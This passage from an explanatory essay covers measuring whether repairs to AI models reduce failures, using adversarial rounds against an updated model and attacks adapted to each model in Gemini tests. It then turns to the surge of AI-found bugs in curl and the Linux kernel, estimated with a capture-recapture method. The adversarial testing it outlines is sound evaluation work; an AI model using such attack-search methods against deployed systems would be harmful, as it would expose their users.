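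Wallace and colleagues made this comparison by testing both the updated model and the original on new sentences in every round. Over the 20 rounds, the share of sentences that fooled the original stayed roughly level, apart from differences between workers, while the share that fooled the updated model fell. The repairs therefore probably caused the fall, rather than the workers getting tired or running out of ideas.

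Old tests and a fresh search can give very different results. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, the improvement over the old model appeared much larger with attacks developed against that model than with attacks adapted to each model.

A fresh search shows whether failures have become harder to find, but the developer also needs to test ordinary requests to find out whether users are better off. Repairing type C lowers the assistant's failure rate from 0.348% to 0.288%, and the developer would need to send about 140,000 randomly sampled requests to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The developer could use fewer requests by testing a sample of real type C requests, together with a general sample large enough to reveal any serious new problem.

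### Whether AI is using up the supply of bugs

If repairs reduce risk, bugs should eventually become harder to find. Searching for bugs takes much less work with AI, so popular open-source software is now a large-scale test of this prediction.

A search that finds mostly harmless bugs can delay repairs to dangerous ones, because people must assess each report. The project behind curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in February 2026 after receiving many that AI had invented. Good reports then began arriving in large numbers. In early October, curl developer Daniel Stenberg told a technical meeting that their rate "does not slow down" (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). Later that month, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the AI-assisted reports were typically accurate, though too wordy. Each report can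 take hours or days to assess, and many describe genuine bugs that are not security vulnerabilities, because AI is still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has had a similar flood. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". Parts of the project may be catching up. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, one of the kernel's subsystems. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Torvalds, who created Linux, thought the worst of the patch flood might be over.

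A peak in patches would not show that the kernel is running out of bugs. The number could fall because people are searching less or because maintainers have cleared a backlog. Developers also keep adding new code with new bugs. Finding each further bug with the same method usually takes more tests. Engineers had already fuzzed and audited curl heavily, so the continuing reports suggest that AI tools can find bugs the older methods missed.

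Duplicate reports are more informative. Suppose one team finds 100 bugs and another, working independently, finds 80, including 40 that the first team also found. Since the first team found half of the second team's bugs, it probably found about half of all the bugs, so there are about 200 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Stenberg says that curl receives duplicates because several people run the same tools. People who do so tend to find the same bugs, so the calculation would underestimate the total.

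This overlap can improve security. If attackers use the same tools as the people reporting bugs to curl, they will tend to find the same vulnerabilities, so fixing those first makes an attack harder even if thousands of other bugs remain. The protection lasts only until attackers get a tool that finds different vulnerabilities, and it doesn't extend to users who haven't installed the fixes.
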